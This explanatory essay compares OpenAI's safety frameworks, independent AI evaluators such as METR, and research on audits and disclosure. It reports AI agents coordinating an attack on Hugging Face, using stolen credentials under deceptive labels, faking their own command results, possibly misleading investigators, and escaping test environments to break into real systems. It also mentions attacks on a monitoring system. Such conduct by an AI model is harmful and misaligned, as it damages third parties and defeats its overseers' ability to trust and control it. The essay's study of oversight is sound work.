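Among AI developers, a document that promises little is a more likely problem than a missing one. OpenAI now has two frameworks. It wrote the Preparedness Framework for its own use and last revised it in April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026 and is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53. For the EU, it serves as the public summary of a fuller document.

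| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | To meet "baseline legal requirements" |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
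| Internal use | Covered | Covered "in some cases" |
| Halting development | Required at the Critical level until safeguards are specified | No equivalent promise |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them on tests | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". It objects most to the lack of a promise to halt development and to the weaker wording on outside testers and internal use. Since only the newer framework exposes OpenAI to fines, the group argues that its omissions cast serious doubt on the company's commitment to everything else in the older framework.

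When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it explained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. On this account, the newer framework arranges the parts that regulators ask about in the form they need, without replacing anything.

The comparison partly supports OpenAI. The newer framework covers two kinds of risk that the older one does not treat as main categories, and it sets a much lower threshold for severe harm because it follows legal definitions. Under the newer framework, OpenAI therefore promises to consider more but do less. OpenAI also continued to act on the older framework after May, for example when it slowed some training in August because of its Astra model.

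OpenAI's narrower legal document is also weak evidence of its intentions. A company that meant to break its voluntary promises would leave them out of anything enforceable, but so would one that meant to keep them, if its lawyers worried about a fine for an honest mistake. SB 53 penalises developers who break the promises in their framework but not those who promise little, so both companies have the same reason to leave promises out, much as companies have an incentive not to run tests.

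OpenAI's wording on internal use is harder to defend. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model evading oversight. OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases and only for risks of that kind, which seems narrower than the act requires. About six weeks after OpenAI published the framework, agents that no customer had used broke out of an internal test.

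The older framework may still have some legal force. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, not only what it writes in its official framework. If OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, California could argue that the claim was unlawful. The state would first need evidence of what OpenAI had done, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

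## Checks by people outside the company

Most of the evidence about an AI company's conduct is inside the company, so outsiders cannot know whether its statements are true until somebody independent checks. A company's statement is weak evidence if the company would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and every developer calls its model safe. A customer told that a model is safe should still put the risk of a serious fault at 20%. Suppose an outside evaluator then examines every model, detects 70% of the faulty ones, raises no false alarms and publishes every result. If the evaluator finds nothing wrong with a model, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 7%.

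If developers can suppress half of the bad findings, an apparently clean result lowers the risk only to 14%. If the evaluator approves every model to keep its clients, the risk stays at 20%.

An outside check therefore depends on four conditions. Access to the evidence and the competence to interpret it determine how many faults an evaluator finds. Independence affects whether the evaluator reports them, and freedom to publish determines whether anyone else learns of them. The best evidence on how much independence matters comes from factories in western India.

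### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose its own auditor, agreed a price and paid the bill. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit system produced unreliable information, even though its rules looked strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who cheated could lose the certificate, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and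 electricity. But an audit could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of sampling and laboratory analysis, and some auditors were evidently writing down readings they had never taken. The board's officials did not believe the reports, so they barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement for two years. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and a random draw put half of them under the new rules, which had four parts.

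1. The experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random. A plant could no longer shop around for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced repeat visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat check was 20%.
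4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the repeat checks.

A team could audit at most 15 plants in a year. If the one-in-five chance of a repeat check applied separately to each plant, a team that falsified its readings at all 15 would have had about a 96% chance of facing at least one repeat check.

The researchers sent the same agency to some of the plants still under the ordinary system to find out how often auditors lied there. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a spotless result would have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, reducing the share to about 6%.

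Some auditors worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work at the two kinds of plant, they found that the same auditors reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid them and someone might repeat their measurements. So the reform did not succeed by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at those with the highest readings. Those plants faced the most severe consequences from an accurate report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A regulator that could close factories backed the audits, so the experiment does not show what honest auditors would achieve without such a regulator.

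It is also unclear which of the four parts had the largest effect, since every plant under the new rules got all of them. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy improved the reports further in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### What carries over to AI

METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's July incident, has done much of the published outside work on frontier developers. It already meets one part of the Gujarat reform, because it relies on donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for its assessments. The reform's other parts have no close equivalent.

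| Part of the reform | Nearest equivalent in AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The developer invites an evaluator |
| Central payment | Donors fund METR; developers supply free use of their models |
| Repeat checks | No regular system |
| Pay for accuracy | An evaluator's reputation |

Outside investigators who depend on a company for access can face some of the same pressure as those it pays. METR lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, and it wrote 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one, much as a plant in Gujarat could hire another auditor. METR is unusually frank about this pressure in its report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).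 The investigators write that their work depends on good relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

Random assignment would remove much of that pressure, but only if developers had to accept whichever evaluator they got, as plants in Gujarat did. It would also need a larger pool of evaluators, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and their staff often know people at the companies. Random assignment would achieve little if every evaluator in the pool had such ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some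 of those employees.

The lack of an agreed measure is probably the hardest problem. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take a sample from the same place and compare it with a legal limit. METR had no comparably simple test when it estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate on Anthropic's own index of capabilities was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

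If one evaluator published 1.9 and a second found 1.4, nobody could easily tell whether the first had been careless or biased, or had made a different reasonable choice. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with whoever checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, similarly said inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that repeating a test may require a model's weights, and that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it.

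Repeat checks would work better for plain facts, such as which tests ran without a monitor or how many alerts staff dismissed, because a second evaluator who counts the same logs should get the same answer. But the checks would have to cover a much larger share of assessments than in Gujarat. If an evaluator does two assessments a year and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance of any check that year is only 36%. With so few assessments, it would make more sense to recheck the central facts of every one.

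### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

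OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The agreed period began on 26 June, although Forlini reported that the investigators could look only at 7 to 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts they reviewed did date from 7 July or later. The questions concerned which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, and how they had reasoned, collaborated and concealed their actions. None concerned the conduct of OpenAI's staff, so the questions did not cover the decision on 27 June to let a test continue, even though it was made during the agreed period.

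The investigators' access improved as they asked for more. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. They noted in a draft that this evidence might be incomplete, but they did not know how much was missing. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. To test this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant traffic.

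Their main discovery was that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, where people had previously assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's own report, published the same day, did not give the number, but the company confirmed METR's figure. The number matters because one rogue agent could be a fluke, while hundreds that join an attack after reading each other's messages point to a weakness in how OpenAI trained or tested them.

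OpenAI held all the data and could have published the figure itself. The investigators helped by finding things out and by being willing to state them plainly.

They had more trouble with competence, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than three people could read in six days. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These assistants missed a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One of them described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled its investigators.

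Some of the records were also false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, showed clear evidence that agents had faked the results of their own commands. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but a successful large one would have been harder to find. Like a pollution auditor, an auditor of AI agents has to worry about dishonest managers, but also has to check whether the agents themselves falsified the records.

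The investigators could not question the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from the company. The agreement also left out the following subjects.

- The earlier incidents in training, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July
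- Whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face
- Whether the misconduct was part of a broader pattern, and how it had arisen in training
- How well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident, and whether its planned repairs would be effective

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how it had trained the internal model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cuts that the report points out.

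OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is the main source for what staff knew in May and June, but METR and Redwood did not see it before publication and did not check it. According to the report, OpenAI engaged external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. That is some reassurance, but for this part of the story OpenAI chose its own checkers, as the plants chose theirs under Gujarat's ordinary system.

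### Evaluators with employee-level access

The July investigation was a one-off visit that OpenAI could have ended at any time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would take the same first step.

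A team from METR had started work under the new arrangement by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to the access Anthropic's risk assessors have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

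On 5 November, METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it since 12 August, a month before the public commitment, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It disclosed at the start of the report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

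Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since a report meant to warn about speed would defeat its purpose if it taught competitors how to speed up. But readers cannot check the conclusion, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, and a second evaluator with the same access would help further. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations. The company already works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

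The clearest benefit so far came from comparing Anthropic's public and private writing. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR could read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

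The public sentence was defensible, but it did not show how close the judgement was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers who had only the public version could not have known how it differed from the other.

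One METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* dates the resulting report to 22 October, three weeks after news that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR. This suggests that the dismissals did not end the relationship between OpenAI and METR, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff now speak less freely to evaluators.

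Closer access also creates a security risk. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company eventually found four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. An evaluator who runs dangerous tests needs containment as good as the developer's, which few small nonprofits can afford. Working on the developer's premises avoids part of this problem but makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

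### Can evaluators do more than warn?

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, was too close to the company and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Seven weeks later METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that it is not too close. The point about authority still stands, because METR's access depends on a promise from Anthropic, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. METR itself explained in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

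Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, shows how little a warning may achieve. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to private information for the report than outside evaluators had previously had. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which they would run without their developer's permission, though not very robustly. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The warning was too general to identify the fault in OpenAI's tests, but it was a good reason to run monitors on them, and no company had a duty to respond to it.

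Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became legally binding only later. Voluntary access could develop in the same way. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding and a legal right of entry would provide much of what the first two parts of the Gujarat reform provided. Amodei had already argued in June for going beyond transparency to compulsory technical tests, like those for aircraft.

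### When an audit becomes a ritual

More access and more evaluators may still produce only more paperwork. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made this argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). From the 1980s, British governments extended auditing beyond company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not easily judge whether a nurse or a lecturer was doing good work, so they checked whether the institution had quality-control procedures and records showing that people followed them.

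Power thought that institutions would either keep the paperwork apart from the real work, as Meyer and Rowan had described, so that the audit changed nothing, or reorganise their work around whatever auditors could check, which might be worse. In both cases the public would be reassured without learning much about conduct. A scandal would not discredit auditing either, because people usually respond to a failed audit by demanding a stricter one.

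At an AI company, an evaluator could confirm that the safety group met and received the test results, and that the right executive signed the decision, without learning whether anyone at the meeting understood the results.

Gujarat's ordinary system fit Power's description almost perfectly. It had qualified auditors, a standard form and a yearly deadline, but some of the readings were invented. The reform kept the form and many of the auditors, yet false reports fell by four-fifths, and the dirtiest plants then cut their pollution. Auditing there had become a ritual because plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody repeated their measurements, and it became useful once those things changed.

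The Gujarat result counters Power's argument best where there is something to measure. His main examples were activities whose quality is hard to measure, and much of what matters in AI safety is also hard to measure, including whether an executive would listen to bad news. Evaluators can still test conduct rather than paperwork. For example, an evaluator could set off a severe alert without notice and time OpenAI's response, rather than confirm that the company has written down its new 30-minute rule for such alerts.

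## Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Honest audits cut pollution in Gujarat because they went to a regulator that could close factories. Most of what AI companies publish goes to people with less power, such as customers, employees, investors and journalists. Economists have measured how factories, mines, hospitals and waterworks respond to disclosure to audiences like these. Disclosure greatly improved conduct in some cases, did little in others, and occasionally made things worse.

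### The action cycle

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the policy researchers Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil asked why some disclosure laws work and others fail. They described an "action cycle" of roughly four steps.

1. People receive the information when they are making a decision it could affect, and in a form they can use.
2. They decide differently because of it.
3. The organisation that disclosed the information notices their reaction and understands the reason for it.
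4. The organisation improves its conduct.

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows change behaviour because both diners and owners respond to them. Diners who see a C eat elsewhere, and the owner cleans the kitchen to win them back. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the American government introduced in 2002 had no such effect, because people did not know what to do differently when the level rose from yellow to orange. The government dropped the scheme in 2011.

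Safety documents about AI models can fail just as early. A developer's report on a new model may run to hundreds of pages, and a manager who wants a model to answer customers' emails will compare prices and quality but is unlikely to read it all. If so, an alarming test result on page 140 won't lose the developer a sale, though a newspaper story about it might.

### When a company has reason to improve

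The last step of the cycle depends on costs. A company that cares only about its own finances will improve if:

cost of improving < added chance of exposure × loss from exposure

The added chance is the chance of exposure if the company leaves a fault alone, minus the chance if it repairs it. The loss covers all harm to the company, such as departing customers, resignations, fines or a lower share price. Suppose a repair costs $3 million.

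| Situation | Added chance of exposure | Loss from exposure | Expected loss | Does the company repair the fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure rule | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | No |
| Disclosure rule, and customers care | 25% | $20 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Disclosure rule, but few customers care | 25% | $8 million | $2 million | No |

If journalists write the same critical story about every AI company whatever it does, the prospect of bad coverage gives a company no reason to be careful.

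The company in the second row may be able to spend $500,000 on hiding the fault, and so bring the chance of exposure back down to 5%. Hiding would then cost it $1.5 million in total, which is less than the repair. A disclosure rule therefore makes both repair and concealment more attractive, and the company's choice depends on how hard concealment is. In this example, the company would prefer the repair only if hiding cost more than $2 million.

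### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in America, can inspect few of the workplaces it oversees. In 2016 it and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, enough to cover less than 1% of 8 million workplaces. In May 2009 OSHA began to use publicity more, with a policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines when an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

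*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity. A factory with a fine of $41,000 is probably much like one with a fine of $39,000, but the first was more likely to get a press release. The probability rose by only 25 to 30 percentage points at the cutoff because regional offices did not follow the policy strictly. Any sudden difference between what happened around factories just above the cutoff and around those just below it should therefore come from the publicity.

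The method fails if employers or inspectors can choose which side of the cutoff a fine falls on. Johnson (2017) checked for this in an earlier draft of the study. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, and fines did not bunch just below it. Johnson also measured later compliance only at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, since inspections that follow an accident or a complaint would have skewed the sample.

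After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations at others in the same sector within five kilometres, a drop of 73%, and serious accidents also fell. Earlier research had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28 to 48%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The estimate in the 2017 draft was 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method, but on either estimate a press release achieves far more than an inspection.

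The size of the effect is puzzling at first. In a given year, OSHA inspected less than 1% of workplaces, and only about 1% of inspections led to fines above the cutoff, so an average employer's chance of appearing in a press release was around one in 10,000. Even if bad publicity cost an employer $10 million, avoiding that risk would be worth only about $1,000 a year.

One explanation is that managers overestimated the risk after reading about a neighbour, and another is that their own workers read the same newspaper and pressed for improvements. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions and not at all in areas with weak ones. Press releases seem to have worked mainly by giving workers an argument, which helped only those with enough bargaining power to use it.

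Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they have bargaining power because competitors are eager to hire them. Johnson's result suggests that a developer's own staff may be among the most important readers of a competitor's incident report.

### Letters about drinking water

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any breaches of drinking-water rules. Suppliers that serve 10,000 people or more must mail it to every household. Smaller suppliers need only display the report in a public place and provide copies on request.

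In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They compared trends among large suppliers, which had to mail their reports to customers, with trends among small ones. Mailing the reports reduced large suppliers' violations by 30 to 44%, from about one every two years to roughly one every three years or a little longer. The most serious violations, those that threaten health, fell by 40 to 57%.

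Bennear and Olmstead point out in *Information disclosure and drinking water quality* that customers could hardly switch suppliers. A household can move to another town or buy bottled water, but people drink only a tiny share of the water they use, so bottled water barely reduces demand. The suppliers also learned nothing new about themselves, because they already had to report violations to the state. Bennear and Olmstead think the most likely explanation is political: managers expected angry residents and cleaned up before the letters went out or soon afterwards. The study did not test this directly.

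The suppliers also took the water samples themselves, and could sometimes avoid a violation by taking more. A supplier that takes at least 40 samples a month breaks the rule on coliform bacteria if more than 5% of them test positive. Three positive samples out of 40 is 7.5%, a violation. If the supplier takes another 20 samples and all of them are clean, the rate falls to exactly 5%, which is not a violation. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead found evidence that suppliers in Massachusetts were doing this. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, but some of the recorded improvement may not reflect cleaner water.

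### Old information in a new place

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010. Congress responded with a rule in that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act. Mine owners that file reports with the SEC must include their safety violations in those reports. If a government inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also announce it in a separate filing within four business days.

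The mine-safety regulator already published the same records on its website, usually within a day of an inspection, but few people visited the site, and working out one company's record took some effort. The rule therefore allows a clean test of whether it matters where information appears.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. After the disclosure rule took effect, violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the SEC filers' mines relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue.

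Christensen and colleagues found little sign that the disaster itself had frightened large listed companies more than small private ones. The two groups had followed similar trends since 2000 and had reacted in the same way to a 2006 safety law, which was passed after earlier disasters and applied to every mine.

Investors were probably part of the reason. A company's share price fell by 0.41% on average when it announced an imminent-danger order, which is $41 million for a company worth $10 billion. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such an announcement as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website.

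Anthropic's own filings with the SEC also reach people who would never read a technical report on a model. A fall in the share price would hurt its managers and staff even though outside investors cannot outvote the founders. But mine investors had a financial reason to dislike danger, because regulators fine unsafe mines and sometimes close them. It is less clear that investors would value an AI company less because its model had behaved dangerously in a test. Some might take the incident as proof of how capable the model was, and object more to a three-month delay in its release than to the incident.

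### Restaurant grades and a disputed success

The best-known success story in this literature has not held up well. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after the change, compared with the rest of California. Their result became a standard argument for simple grades of all kinds.

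Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more data and concluded that the finding was wrong. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak adds 25. When the outbreak ends, admissions fall from 125 to 100, a 20% drop, even if restaurants are no cleaner.

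Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell sharply in other Southern California counties in 1998, although none of them had changed how it graded restaurants. Ho and colleagues also objected that the original study had left out one of the most common causes of food poisoning. Their most general criticism was that a few outbreaks account for most admissions, so over a short period chance alone often produces an apparent effect. Better methods avoid these false positives, but with this data they could not reliably detect even a large real effect.

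In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but conceded that the fall in Los Angeles was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and was statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California. The outbreak would explain this pattern. Improvements at restaurants in neighbouring counties could also explain it, but the outbreak, which Ho and colleagues propose, is the simpler explanation. We therefore don't know whether the grades prevented illness.

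There is better evidence that diners and restaurants respond to hygiene scores. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Weijia Dai and Michael Luca worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. When Yelp began to show hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to get a second.

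However, fewer warnings do not always mean cleaner kitchens. Research by Daniel Ho, cited by the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. A bad grade can ruin a small business, and an inspector who has to deliver it in person may prefer to give a higher one.

### Surgeons who avoid sick patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates from coronary bypass operations for each hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. It found that surgeons in the two states shifted their operations towards healthier patients, sicker patients had worse results, and treatment cost more overall. The paper concluded that the report cards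 had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Surgeons may be tempted to turn away high-risk patients to make their results look better. If a surgeon has 80 patients with a 2% risk of dying in the operation and 20 with a 10% risk, on average 3.6 of the 100 will die. Turning away the 20 riskier patients would cut the death rate from 3.6% to 2% without any improvement in the surgeon's skill.

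Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should have removed this advantage. But a surgeon who examines a patient can often notice risks that the formula leaves out. If the formula puts the risk at 6% and the surgeon can tell it is really 10%, operating on such patients will still worsen the surgeon's score on average.

An AI company that had to publish its number of safety incidents would face the same temptation. The easiest way to lower the number is to run fewer difficult tests or make them easier. With such surgeons in mind, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any public review should judge the decision and not its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the people in charge had disclosed the evidence, stated how uncertain they were and answered warnings in writing. An executive could then defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

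### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore studied another way disclosure can backfire in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The amounts below are approximate.

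| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average estimate by the volunteer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| From high estimates, without the volunteer knowing | $20 | $17 |
| From high estimates, and the volunteer knew | $24 | $18 |

Volunteers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough. Advisers exaggerated more once the conflict was disclosed, perhaps because they expected the discount or because they felt that a warned volunteer was responsible for the result. Volunteers ended up further from the truth after disclosure than before it.

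This was a laboratory game with small sums of money, and a professional adviser with a reputation to protect might behave better. Even so, the result is a reason not to be too impressed when an AI company admits that its safety tests are imperfect, or when an evaluator admits that it depends on the company's goodwill. Such admissions are honest and useful to a careful reader, but the reader still has to guess how far to discount the claims that come with them, and will probably discount too little.

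### What the successes have in common

In the studies with the clearest benefits, people received the information without having to look for it, whether in the post, in the local newspaper or in a filing that investors already read. The mine-safety records are the best evidence that this matters, because the facts had been public for years before they appeared in filings.

The readers could also act in ways that hurt the company. Workers could bargain, residents could complain to local politicians, and funds could sell shares. Johnson found no effect where workers had little bargaining power. It seems to matter less whether the readers are customers, the usual intended audience for disclosure policies.

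Who controls the measurement matters just as much. Government inspectors counted the violations in mines and factories, so the main way for owners to lower the count was to make their sites safer. Some surgeons improved their figures by choosing which patients to treat, and some water suppliers did so by choosing how many samples to take. AI companies mostly choose their own tests, so they are more like the surgeons than the mine owners.

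The older studies take the last condition for granted, so it is easy to overlook. A factory owner who reads about a neighbour's missing guardrail knows how to install one, and water suppliers know how to kill bacteria. Some faults in AI have equally ordinary remedies, such as cutting off a test environment from the internet. Others have no known remedy, including a tendency to deceive that persists despite every attempt to train it away. If a company can't repair a fault that has been disclosed, it can only stop, carry on and take the criticism, or make the fault harder to see.

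Public grades for AI companies meet few of these conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has experts grade the leading developers on safety about twice a year.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| xAI | D | Fail |
| DeepSeek | D | Fail |

The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the second from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and the press coverage of it. Several companies weakened important commitments between the two editions, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta, by contrast, rose from sixth place to fourth.

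The grades might have fallen further without the index, but nobody can tell, because every large developer receives a grade and there is no ungraded one to compare them with. Low grades clearly did not shame xAI or DeepSeek into improving, however. Customers can use a company's products without seeing its grade, unlike diners, who pass a restaurant's grade on the way in. A company can also raise some of its marks by writing better policies, which may not change its behaviour.

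### Face analysis: an early test on AI products

The closest thing to a controlled study of AI companies concerns much simpler products. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female, using pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the three companies and sent them the results.

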